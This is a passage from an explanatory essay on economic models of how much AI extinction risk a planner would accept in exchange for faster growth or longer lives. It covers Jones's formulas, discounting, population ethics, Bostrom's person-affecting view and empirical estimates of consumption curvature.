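Jones derives the same formula, multiplied by a starting population that later cancels.

The first term, ū/r, is the welfare of a society that has unlimited consumption from the first day. The rest is negative when γ is above 1, because a society that still has to grow falls short of that ideal. It helps to give the size of the shortfall its own letter:

S = 1 / [(γ−1) × (r + (γ−1)g)]

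All that faster growth can do is reduce S. If S0 is the shortfall with ordinary growth and S1 the shortfall with AI, the break-even formula becomes

**δ\* = (S0 − S1) / (ū/r − S1)**

The top line is the welfare that AI adds. The bottom line is the total welfare of a future in which AI succeeds.

### The log case

With log utility there is no ceiling to fall short of, and the sum is simpler. Utility in year t is v + gt, where v is the value of a year of life today. The constant v contributes v/r. Growth adds g to utility every year, and each addition lasts for ever, so it is worth g/r from the year it begins. An endless series of such additions is worth g/r². Total welfare is v/r + g/r², and putting this into the break-even formula gives

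**δ\* = (g1 − g0) / (r × v + g1)**

where g0 is ordinary growth and g1 is growth with AI. With g1 at 10%, g0 at 2%, r at 2% and v at 6, the cutoff is 0.08 / (0.12 + 0.10), or 36%. The same answer comes from the totals. Declining AI is worth 300 + 50 = 350, adopting it and surviving is worth 300 + 250 = 550, and 1 − 350/550 is 36%.

Jones reports 35% because he uses γ = 1.01, which avoids dividing by zero in the general formula. With this value, the constant ū is 106, the two totals are 349.5 and 538.1, and the cutoff is 35.0%.

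About 74% of the gain behind this figure comes from years more than half a century ahead, and 41% from years more than a century ahead, when 10% growth would have made people at least 22,000 times as rich as they are now. Apart from the discount for time, a planner with log utility values each further doubling of consumption as much as the first. If the 10% growth lasted only 40 years and then fell back to 2%, consumption would still rise 55-fold in that time, but the cutoff would drop from 36% to 24%.

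### With γ at 2 and 3

When γ is 2, ū is 7, so a society with unlimited consumption from the first day would have a total utility of 7/0.02, or 350.

- Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

The maximum acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The planner gains 16.7 if humanity survives and loses 325 if it doesn't, so the odds of survival must be at least about 20 to 1 for the gamble to be worth taking.

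AI removes two-thirds of the shortfall here, but the shortfall was only 25 units of welfare, compared with the 325 that society already expects to have. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, made the same point about his own life: "I don't need a fourth flat screen TV, or a third iPhone." He wants more days to enjoy what he has.

With γ at 3, ū is 6.5 and the ideal total welfare is 325. Welfare falls short of this by 0.5/(0.02 + 0.04) = 8.3 without AI and by 0.5/(0.02 + 0.20) = 2.3 with it, leaving 316.7 and 322.7. The maximum acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 316.7/322.7 = 1.9%.

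When γ is 2, the gain also arrives much earlier than with log utility. Only 20% of it comes from more than 50 years ahead, and less than 3% from more than 100 years ahead. If the 10% growth ended after 40 years, the cutoff would fall only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Whether AI-driven growth can last for centuries therefore matters a great deal to a planner with log utility but hardly at all to one with a γ of 2.

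### What a singularity is worth

Suppose now that AI makes consumption infinite on the day of adoption. With γ above 1 the shortfall disappears and welfare is ū/r. That is a finite number, 350 when γ is 2, because each year's utility cannot exceed ū and discounting keeps the sum of all the years finite. The cutoff is then S0 divided by ū/r. Replacing ū with v + 1/(γ−1) gives Jones's singularity formula:

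**δ\* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g0/r)**

The fraction containing v is the cutoff if consumption would otherwise stay constant. It is 1/7 when γ is 2, which is the 14% in the earlier example, and 1/13, or 7.7%, when γ is 3.

The fraction that contains g0 corrects for ordinary growth, which would have delivered much of the gain anyway. With γ at 2, a society stuck at today's consumption for ever would have a shortfall of 50. Ordinary growth of 2% cuts that to 25 without any help from AI, so only half of the possible gain is left for a singularity to provide. With γ at 3, only a third is left. The results are:

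- γ = 1.01: 0.943 × 0.990 = 93%
- γ = 2: 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%
- γ = 3: 1/13 × 1/3 = 2.6%

The 93% singularity cutoff is for γ = 1.01, where utility has a ceiling too high for any physical economy to get near. Moving halfway from today's utility to that ceiling would take 100 doublings of consumption, a factor of about 10^30, compared with one doubling at γ = 2. The cutoff also depends on using γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility. It is 57% at γ = 1.1 and 100% at γ = 1.

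That last result means that a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which Jones calls "unappealing". If success is infinitely good, a 1% chance and a 99% chance of success are both infinitely good too, so the calculation gives the planner no reason to prefer the safer project.

For the higher values of γ, Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% "would be just as good" as a singularity, and harsimony wrote that moving from 10% to infinite growth "barely changes the results". Harsimony's remark is accurate for the cases it refers to, in which AI also lengthens lives, but slightly overstated for consumption alone. With γ at 2, growth of 10% provides two-thirds of the benefit of a singularity, and moving to a singularity raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%, or by nearly half. Both cutoffs are small, and no improvement in AI's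 economic performance could raise the cutoff above 7.1%.

Ordinary growth also weakens the case for AI in Jones's simpler model, where society decides how many years to run it. The published calculation assumes that growth stops when the AI does. Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, let consumption keep growing by 2% a year afterwards. This shortened the best time to run the AI, with the largest drop being from 37 years to 15. With some other settings, it fell to zero. Houlden found that continued growth made much less difference when AI-driven growth was very fast.

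### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the main case and leaves the others alone.

| Case | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case: 10% growth, starting now | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI growth of 4% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| AI growth of 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary growth of 1% | 41% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Year of life worth 3 | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
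| Year of life worth 11 | 25% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% growth starts after 20 years | 28% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

If AI raises growth from 2% to 4%, the log formula gives a cutoff of 0.02 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 12.5%. With γ at 2, the shortfall falls from 25 to 1/0.06 = 16.7, welfare is 333.3, and the cutoff is 8.3/333.3, or 2.5%. Doubling ordinary growth, which would be without precedent in modern American history, therefore justifies about half the risk that 10% growth does when γ is 2. Tripling growth from 10% to 30% adds little more than a percentage point to the cutoff when γ is 2, because little shortfall is left to remove, but nearly doubles it under log utility.

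The 2% baseline is uncertain. Jones suggested in San Francisco that electricity, antibiotics and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may only be the next big idea needed to keep it at 2%. If growth would fall to 1% without AI, the cutoff for 10% growth rises to 7.3% with γ at 2. Under the same assumption, even an AI that only held growth at 2%, and so never showed up as an acceleration in the statistics, would justify some risk. The cutoff would be 0.01 / (0.12 + 0.02), or 7%, with log utility, and 2.6% with γ at 2.

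American evidence puts v, the value of a year of life, between 3 and 11, compared with the baseline of 6. Changing v alters the welfare society could lose, but not the gain from faster growth. When γ is 2, AI growth adds 16.7 units of welfare whatever v is, while the welfare at stake without AI is 175 if v is 3 and 575 if v is 11. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore almost inversely proportional to v at the higher values of γ. When γ is 2 or 3, varying v within this range changes the cutoff more than raising AI growth from 10% to 30%. With log utility, the two changes have about the same effect.

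In the last row, society takes the whole risk today, but growth doesn't speed up for 20 years. With log utility, the gain from AI was 200 units without the delay. Discounting over 20 years reduces it to 67% of its value, or 134 units, so the cutoff is 134 / (350 + 134), or 28%.

A 20-year delay lowers the cutoff more with γ at 2 than with log utility. Discounting again reduces the gain to 67% of its original size, but people will also be about 1.5 times as rich by then, so further consumption is worth less to them. That reduces the remaining gain to 67% again, leaving 45% of the original. The gain falls from 16.7 units to 7.5, and the cutoff is 7.5/332.5, or 2.3%. In general, each year of delay shrinks the gain by about r + (γ−1)g0, which is 2% with log utility, 4% with γ at 2 and 6% with γ at 3. Even a full singularity, if it came 20 years after the risk was taken, would justify a risk of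 only 3.3% with γ at 2, less than immediate growth of 10% would justify.

The cutoff depends on whether the extinction risk comes before the faster growth or with it. If the risk were also delayed by 20 years and arrived with the growth, a society deciding at that point would accept a risk of up to 35% with log utility and 3.2% with γ = 2. These cutoffs are lower than today's only because people would be richer and have more to lose.

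The same arithmetic shows how much a delay in adopting AI must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. With γ at 2, starting 10% growth a year later means a loss of 0.65 units, compared with 3.4 for each percentage point of extinction risk. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or by 0.7 with log utility. The true thresholds are slightly lower, because waiting also postpones the danger. In most cases in Houlden's extension of the simpler model, a six-month pause that cut a yearly risk of 1% by only a tenth or a twentieth reduced total welfare, because it delayed growth.

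### Slow gains and early dangers

Jones now expects a long delay before growth speeds up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. The tasks that machines cannot do are weak links that hold back everything that depends on them.

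Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, turn this into a formula. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so even infinite productivity in some tasks would raise output by a finite amount. Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%.

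Automating all cognitive labour would do more, but less than one might expect. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 18%. In a similar illustration from Jones's essay, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The blog adds that land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change will also limit growth.

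A single jump of 19%, with growth of 2% before and after, justifies much less risk than permanent growth of 10%. With log utility, the jump adds 0.174 to utility every year, or 8.7 units in total, which makes the cutoff 8.7/358.7, or 2.4%. With γ at 2, it reduces the shortfall from 25 to 21, and the cutoff is 1.2%. So even a planner with log utility, who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for permanent 10% growth, would refuse a 3% chance for an AI that did all the world's thinking but left the growth rate at 2%.

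That calculation leaves out research. If AI produces new ideas, those ideas automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop in two ways.

In one version, machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business as a whole over the past 70 years. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If growth rose to 2.5% immediately and stayed there forever, the maximum acceptable risk would be 3.4% with log utility and 0.8% with γ = 2. Later growth depends on whether some tasks always need people, but the simulated paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption starting 75 years from now would justify a risk of no more than 0.4%.

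In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Incomes reach 1.4 times the old trend after about ten years, 2.4 times after 20 and 7.4 times after 30. If growth is steady between those points, the shortfall with γ at 2 falls from 25 to about 11.3, and the maximum acceptable risk is 13.7/338.7, or 4%. This is slightly lower than for an economy that moves to 10% growth today and stays there, because growth starts more slowly and the early years count for so much. If income did become infinite, a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

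In May 2026, Jones presented a newer version of the fast simulation, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of his talks, argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. For a planner with γ at 2, this disagreement changes the maximum acceptable risk by at most about three percentage points, because the cutoff is already 4% in the fast simulation and would be 7.1% with a singularity today. The disagreement matters far more for anyone with preferences close to log utility.

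Jones points out that the danger could arrive before the other links improve. An AI that surpasses people at software engineering could already help someone attack a bank or a laboratory, yet by Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic it would raise output by about 2% at most. If that were the only gain, the cutoff would be about 0.3% with log utility and 0.15% with γ at 2. Society would probably gain more eventually, since better software speeds up research. Most attacks on a bank or a laboratory would also fall far short of extinction. But if the risk arrives 20 years before growth reaches 10%, the cutoff falls from 36% to 28% with log utility and from 4.9% to 2.3% with γ at 2.

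## Adding longer lives and the weight of future generations

If AI only raises survivors' consumption, a planner with γ at 2 or 3 will accept very little extinction risk. But an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, the maximum acceptable risk for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. In the SIEPR article, Jones calls this kind of jump the surprise of the exercise.

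### Why extra years escape the ceiling

Extra consumption adds less to each year of life as people get richer, while an extra year of life adds a full year's worth of utility. Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because the planner can compare lives saved directly with lives put at risk, without adjusting either for the diminishing utility of consumption.

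Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. An AI halves that chance but adds a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. Each person's chance of surviving the next 40 years is 67% either way, so they get the extra growth with no extra risk of death.

Population growth offsets extinction risk in the same way. In Jones's simpler model, where society decides how long to run the AI, Houlden considers an AI that also makes the population grow. Population growth of 0.5% a year offsets half of a 1% yearly extinction risk. By Houlden's rule, a planner with γ = 2 would then run the AI for 11 years, until consumption had tripled, instead of stopping after four and a half years.

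### Halving the death rate

The main case has a death rate of 1% at every age, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI cuts the rate to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The effective discount rate, r, falls from 2% to 1.5%, because fewer deaths mean the planner counts more people at every later date.

With γ at 2, total welfare without AI is still 325. With AI, it is now 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

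The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Most of this comes from longer lives, because if the AI lengthened lives but left growth at 2%, the total with AI would be 466.7 − 28.6, or 438.1, and the cutoff would still be 25.8%.

| What AI changes | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises to 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Death rate halves | 28% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Both | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

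The cutoff for longer lives hardly depends on curvature or on the value of a year of life. Curvature moves the growth-only cutoff from 35% to 1.9%. With γ at 2, raising the value of a year of life from 3 to 11 years of consumption lowers the growth-only cutoff from 8.7% to 2.8%, but lowers the cutoff for longer lives only from 26.5% to 25.5%.

The reason is easiest to see when people are already so well off that growth adds nothing. Total welfare is then ū/r, and the cutoff is

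δ* = 1 − (ū/0.02) / (ū/0.015) = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%

The constant ū cancels because the planner is trading years of life for years of life, so it doesn't matter how good each year is. As γ rises, people get closer to the ceiling even without AI, and the cutoff approaches 25% from above. In general, the limit is the fall in the death rate divided by the original discount rate, which here is 0.5/2.

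Even small medical gains can raise the acceptable risk considerably. With γ at 2, an AI that cut the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, without raising growth would justify an extinction risk of 5.2%. That is slightly more than permanent growth of 10% would justify by itself.

But halving the death rate extends life far more in the model than it would in reality, because the model's people never age. A 90-year-old in the model is no more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old. Real adults' death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so halving the rate at every age would postpone the typical death by about eight years, compared with a hundred in the model. If lives lengthened from 80 years to 88, with the same number of births and no discounting, the cutoff would be 1 − 80/88, or about 9%. Doubling the human lifespan would require slowing or stopping ageing. Jones calls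 the assumed change large, and the 25% to 30% cutoffs apply only to an AI that achieves it.

### Discounting the future less

Many philosophers think it wrong to give people's well-being less weight just because they live later. Longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve very great weight, therefore calls for a low discount rate. Jones finds that whether a lower rate raises or lowers the maximum acceptable risk depends on whether AI lengthens lives.

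If a singularity doesn't lengthen lives, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less risk. With γ at 2, the maximum acceptable risk is 7.1% when the discount rate r is 2%, 4.8% when r is 1% and 0.7% when r is 0.1%. As r falls toward zero, the value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit, but the benefit of a singularity doesn't. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway. At a rate of zero, the planner would accept no risk.

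To see what happens when AI lengthens lives, Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. A negative figure means that births add people faster than the planner discounts the future. Adding the death rate gives r, which is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% when AI halves the death rate. If time preference minus the birth rate were −0.5% or lower, total welfare with AI would be infinite.

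| Cutoff for an immediate singularity | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, same death rate | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Main case, death rate halved | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Less discounting, same death rate | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Less discounting, death rate halved | 99% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

A planner with γ = 3 would refuse a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, but would accept a 90% risk if the same AI also halved the death rate.

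Halving the death rate lowers r by half a percentage point in every case, but this matters more when r is already small. Cutting r from 2% to 1.5% makes the future worth a third more. Cutting it from 0.55% to 0.05% makes the future worth 11 times as much, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%. When γ is 2, the future is worth about 1,234 units without AI and 14,000 with it.

### Longer lives or more people?

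Longer lives and additional people have the same effect in the formula behind these figures. Raising the birth rate by half a percentage point would lower r by as much as cutting the death rate by half a point, and would produce the same 29% and 91%.

In Jones's calculation, the birth rate stays the same when the death rate falls, so the population with AI grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than the population without it, forever. At a discount rate of 0.05%, half the value of the future with AI comes from more than 1,386 years ahead. By then, the population with AI would be about 1,000 times as large as the population without it. The 91% is mainly due to those future people.

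The comparison looks even stranger if the planner has no time preference, because −0.45% then means a birth rate of 0.45%, well below the death rate of 1%. Humanity would shrink by half every 126 years without AI and every 1,386 years with it. The planner accepts a 91% risk of immediate extinction to avoid what is in effect a gradual extinction.

Jones addresses the worry about population growth with a second example, in which 100 million people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount the future. If everyone lives for exactly 100 years, the population is 10 billion. If everyone lives for 200 years, it is 20 billion. Welfare doubles, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%. The same people are born either way, so the whole gain comes from longer lives.

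Jones concludes that the growing population is not important to the result, which is only half right. With a steady number of births, a lower discount rate still raises the cutoff. A person with a yearly death rate m and a time preference ρ can expect 1/(ρ + m) discounted years of life. Halving the death rate from 1% raises that number enough to justify a risk of 17% if ρ is 2%, 25% if it is 1% and 50% if it is zero. The reversal therefore still occurs with steady births, but the cutoff cannot exceed 50% at any discount rate. The figures above 90% depend on a population gap that never stops widening.

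The 50% figure assumes that births stay the same when people live longer. If the planet could hold only 10 billion people, lives of 200 years would leave room for only half as many births. The number of people alive at any time wouldn't change, so a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone alive would see no gain from longer lives, and the cutoff for γ = 2 would go back to 4.9%.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a planner who adds up everyone's well-being with one who cares about the average in each period. A higher death rate leads the first planner to give less weight to later years, because deaths reduce the number of people. The death rate doesn't enter the second planner's calculation, so that planner has no reason to accept any extinction risk in exchange for a lower death rate. Most people would find that hard to accept,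 since dying at 80 instead of 160 seems a loss to the person who dies, even if someone else replaces them.

Jones's assumption about the death rate without AI matters at least as much. He lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI but keeps the death rate at 1% for ever, although medicine would probably keep improving, as it has for more than a century. Suppose that ordinary research would halve the death rate 50 years from now. Leaving consumption aside, the 25% cutoff in the main case falls to 16%, and the 91% cutoff with less discounting falls to 22%. With a steady number of births and no discounting, the cutoff falls to zero, because AI would only bring forward a benefit that an unlimited number of later people would have had anyway. Ordinary growth undermines the case for a singularity for the same reason.

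### Separating a person's impatience from society's

In the working paper, the same discount rate describes both how people weigh their own later years against their earlier ones and how society weighs later generations against the present one. A planner who lowers it for the sake of future generations must therefore also treat each person as more patient.

Jones's 2024 version discounts the later years of a person's life separately from the lives of people born later. As Houlden explains, the planner first calculates each person's lifetime well-being, discounting each later year for that person's impatience and the chance of dying before reaching it. The planner then adds up these lifetimes, discounting those of people born later at a separate social rate. A longtermist can set the social rate near zero and still respect the impatience that people show when they borrow and save.

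If people discount their own future at 1% and face a death rate of 1%, a lifetime is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, a lifetime is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or 66.7. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. This is the same limit as before, but here it comes from people's own impatience and lifespan and doesn't depend on population growth. The cutoff would be 17% if people discounted their own future at 2%, and 50% if they didn't discount it at all.

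The social rate now hardly matters, and the cutoffs above 90% no longer appear. The rate discounts the lives of people born in a given year by the same proportion with or without AI, so it cancels out, as population size does. With γ at 2, a steady number of births and an AI that brings both a singularity and the halved death rate, the cutoff is 27.7% at a social rate of 2% and 25.3% at a social rate of 0.1%. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that people with γ at 3 would still accept a risk of about 25% even at a social rate of zero.

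As in the earlier version, a low social discount rate rules out gambling for consumption alone. Under the same assumptions but without longer lives, the maximum acceptable risk for a singularity is 3.6% at a social discount rate of 2%, but only 0.3% at 0.1%.

### Counting only the people alive now

The planner's main reason to refuse large risks is the number of people still to be born. In a 2026 paper, Nick Bostrom instead takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks whether launching superintelligence would raise their life expectancy.

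Bostrom's 97% cutoff comes from comparing 40 remaining years of life without AI to 1,400 with it. The 40 is global life expectancy, about 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded down. The 1,400 is roughly 1/0.0007, because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a death rate of about 0.07% a year.

Bostrom also allows for life after AI to be better as well as longer. If m0 and m1 are the death rates before and after, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after, the cutoff is

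δ* = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Bostrom calculates that the 97% cutoff rises to 98.6% if life after AI is twice as good. Quality makes more difference when the gain in years is small. For an AI that adds only 20 years of life, the 33% cutoff rises to 67% if life is twice as good and to 93% if it is ten times as good.

Jones's utility curve rules out improvements of that size. With γ at 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7/6 of its value to an average American today. With that limit, 20 extra years would justify a risk of 43%, not 67% or 93%.

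Two further adjustments lower the 97% cutoff, and discounting has much more effect than diminishing returns to extra years. If people discount their own future at 3% a year, this adds 3 percentage points to both death rates, 2.5% and 0.07%, and the cutoff falls to 44%. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that extra years lose value as they accumulate. To account for this, Bostrom uses a mild curvature of 0.26 from health economics. Applied to the total length of life, it cuts the acceptable risk for doubling one's remaining years from 50% to 40%, but the cutoff for 1,400 years only from 97% to 93%.

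Putting Bostrom's death rate of 0.07% into the main case of Jones's working paper gives a cutoff of about 50% for γ = 2. So the gap between 29% and 97% arises both because Bostrom assumes that AI almost abolishes death instead of halving it and because he gives full weight to a year of life a thousand years from now.

People alive today would also disagree among themselves. If an AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while a person with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%.

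### Existing people or everyone who might live

The case for counting only existing people begins with the idea that a person who never exists loses nothing. People who die of disease and old age, about 170,000 a day by Bostrom's count, do lose something, and Bostrom argues that everyone now alive will die too if superintelligence is never built. Governments and voters also seldom give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

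Existing people can still reject the gamble. In a reply to Bostrom's paper, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and stands to gain decades on Bostrom's figures. He writes that he wants to survive to 65. A rule that counts only people alive on the day of the decision also gives no weight to a child born the following year, who would seem to have as strong a claim as a newborn alive that day.

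The argument for counting future people is that when someone is born doesn't change how much their life matters. On this view, the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year and lives of 100 years. Extinction would then cost 10 quadrillion years of life. If AI gave 1,400-year lives to the 8 billion people alive now, and later generations would have done equally well without it, the gain would be about 11 trillion years. That is about a thousandth of the loss, so the maximum acceptable risk is roughly 0.1%.

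If AI instead doubled the lifespan of everyone who will ever be born, and nothing else could, the cutoff would be 50% again. For someone who counts all future people, the acceptable risk depends less on how much AI could lengthen lives than on whether people could get the same gain later by a safer route. Bostrom's earlier work also counted all future people, and found that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper leaves that analysis aside.

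Growiec and Prettner show why extinction and ordinary death compare differently for an individual than for a family. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between them, because both end that person's life. A family can make up for ordinary deaths by having children, but not for extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, only extinction threatens the family's future.

Jones's planner misses part of this difference. In the working paper, births are a fixed percentage of the population, so if 10% of people died today, the population would be 10% smaller forever. The planner therefore treats that disaster as no better than a 10% chance of extinction. If the survivors had more children until numbers recovered, the population would be smaller for perhaps a few generations, while extinction would still prevent all future generations. Allowing for recovery would not change the cutoff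 formula, which compares AI only with an undisturbed future. But it weakens the claim that extinction risk and ordinary mortality are in the same units for anyone who cares about descendants.

In Jones's simulations of how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, the best budget averages 8.1% of GDP when future generations are given no weight. Counting even one future generation, the same size as the present one, more than doubles that average, to 18.4%.

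Counting everyone also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Houlden mentions in passing. A planner who maximises expected total welfare should accept a coin toss between extinction and slightly more than double humanity's total welfare. After each win, the planner should accept the same bet again, even though the chance of surviving ten such bets is less than one in a thousand.

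## Choosing how fast extra consumption loses value

If AI's only benefit is higher consumption, the maximum acceptable extinction risk depends more on γ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value, than on how fast the economy grows. With permanent growth of 10% a year, the maximum is 36% under log utility (γ = 1), 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3.

With γ at 1.5, the constant term is 6 + 1/0.5, or 8, so unlimited consumption from the first day would be worth 8/0.02, or 400. Finite consumption reduces this by 2/(0.02 + 0.01) = 66.7 without AI, to 333.3, and by 2/(0.02 + 0.05) = 28.6 with AI, to 371.4. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 333.3/371.4, or 10%. A singularity removes the reduction and raises the cutoff to 1 − 333.3/400, or 17%.

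Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 halves the maximum acceptable risk for 10% growth. Keeping γ at 1.5 and lowering AI growth from 10% to 4% has about the same effect. Economists who differ only by 0.5 on γ would therefore disagree about the acceptable risk as much as economists with very different forecasts of AI-driven growth.

When γ is below 1, the planner may accept any risk short of certain extinction, even without a singularity. This happens when utility grows faster than discounting shrinks it, which makes total welfare infinite. For example, if γ is under 0.8 and consumption grows by 10% a year, utility eventually grows by more than 2% a year, enough to outpace a 2% discount rate. The tables in Growiec and Prettner include such a case. With γ at 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, the maximum acceptable risk is 40% if AI-driven growth is 5%, but at 10% growth the planner accepts any risk below 100%.

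### What people's choices reveal about γ

Economists infer γ from how people work, save, insure themselves, invest and pay for safety. The answers differ a lot.

*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) estimates γ from how people change their working hours when their pay changes. Suppose wages rise by 1%. An hour of work now buys 1% more, but the worker is also 1% richer, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less. The reward for an extra hour therefore changes by about (1 − γ)%. If γ were 3, a pay rise would make an extra hour less rewarding and people would cut their hours sharply, which they don't. Across 33 sets of estimates, the paper finds an average γ of 0.71, ranging from 0.15 to 1.78.

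That calculation would understate γ if having a job made spending more enjoyable or more necessary, for example because workers need cars and buy lunch. But people who lose their jobs cut their consumption by less than 10%, so the effect cannot be large. Allowing for the largest effect consistent with the evidence raises Chetty's average to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require hours to fall more steeply when wages rise than any of the studies found.

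People look far more cautious when they buy insurance or investments. In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell says that investors hold bonds although shares earn much more, as if extra money lost its value very quickly. Yet he adds that the same investors save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if it lost its value slowly. Economists call the first pattern the equity premium puzzle.

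Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies of how consumption moves with investment returns. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, the average γ was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that modellers systematically assume higher values than researchers estimate. This matters because a modeller who picks 2 or 3 out of convention gets a much lower cutoff.

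Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, estimated γ by putting hypothetical choices to 278 Americans in 2005 and repeating the questions with 207 of them six months later. One question asks whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like yours than $4,000 would to a similar family with twice your income. Someone who finds the two equal has a γ of 2. If the second sum had to be $2,000 for the two to be equal, γ would be 1, and if it had to be $8,000, γ would be 3. Readers can find their own γ by choosing the second sum that makes the two equal.

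Other questions covered risky jobs, delayed purchases and gifts to grown-up children. The median γ ranged from 0.6 to 13.2 across topics. It was lowest for moving spending between years and highest for gifts to children and small risks to income. Hypothetical questions are hard to answer and the sample was small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the wide range makes it hard to believe that a single γ describes all of a person's choices.

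The last kind of evidence, and the most directly relevant to the gamble, is how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In Jones's formula, when a person becomes 1% richer, the dollar value of a year of life rises by about (γ + 1/v)%. With v at 6, subtracting 1/6 from the measured response gives γ. Robinson and colleagues' average response of 1.5% implies a γ of about 1.3, and their range implies 0.9 to 2.4. The 1% that the US health department assumes would imply 0.8.

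The table shows what each kind of evidence would mean for an AI that raised growth to 10% for ever.

| Evidence | γ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, average (Chetty) | 0.71 | any risk short of certainty |
| Hours of work, with the largest adjustment (Chetty) | 0.97 | 41% |
| Consumption and returns, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 36% |
| Value of life and income, average | 1.3 | 14% |
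| Consumption and returns, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 4.9% to 0.3% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5 and cite Chetty in support, though 1.5 is near the top of Chetty's range. harsimony also gives about 1.5 as the measured value. A γ of 1.5 is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has measured that value for the choice between extinction and enormous wealth.

### From a pay rise to a fifty-fold rise

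Nearly all of this evidence comes from changes of a few per cent, or at most a doubling. The gamble offers consumption 55 times today's level after 40 years, and far more after that.

One reason for doubt is that small losses can hurt disproportionately. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* studies people committed to goods that are costly to give up, such as a home. If a household's income falls by 5%, it keeps the home and takes the whole cut out of food and travel. If income falls by half, it moves. People are therefore more averse to moderate changes in income than to large ones, and a γ measured on moderate changes is too high for large ones. Kimball and colleagues also found that people are more cautious about small risks to income than about large ones.

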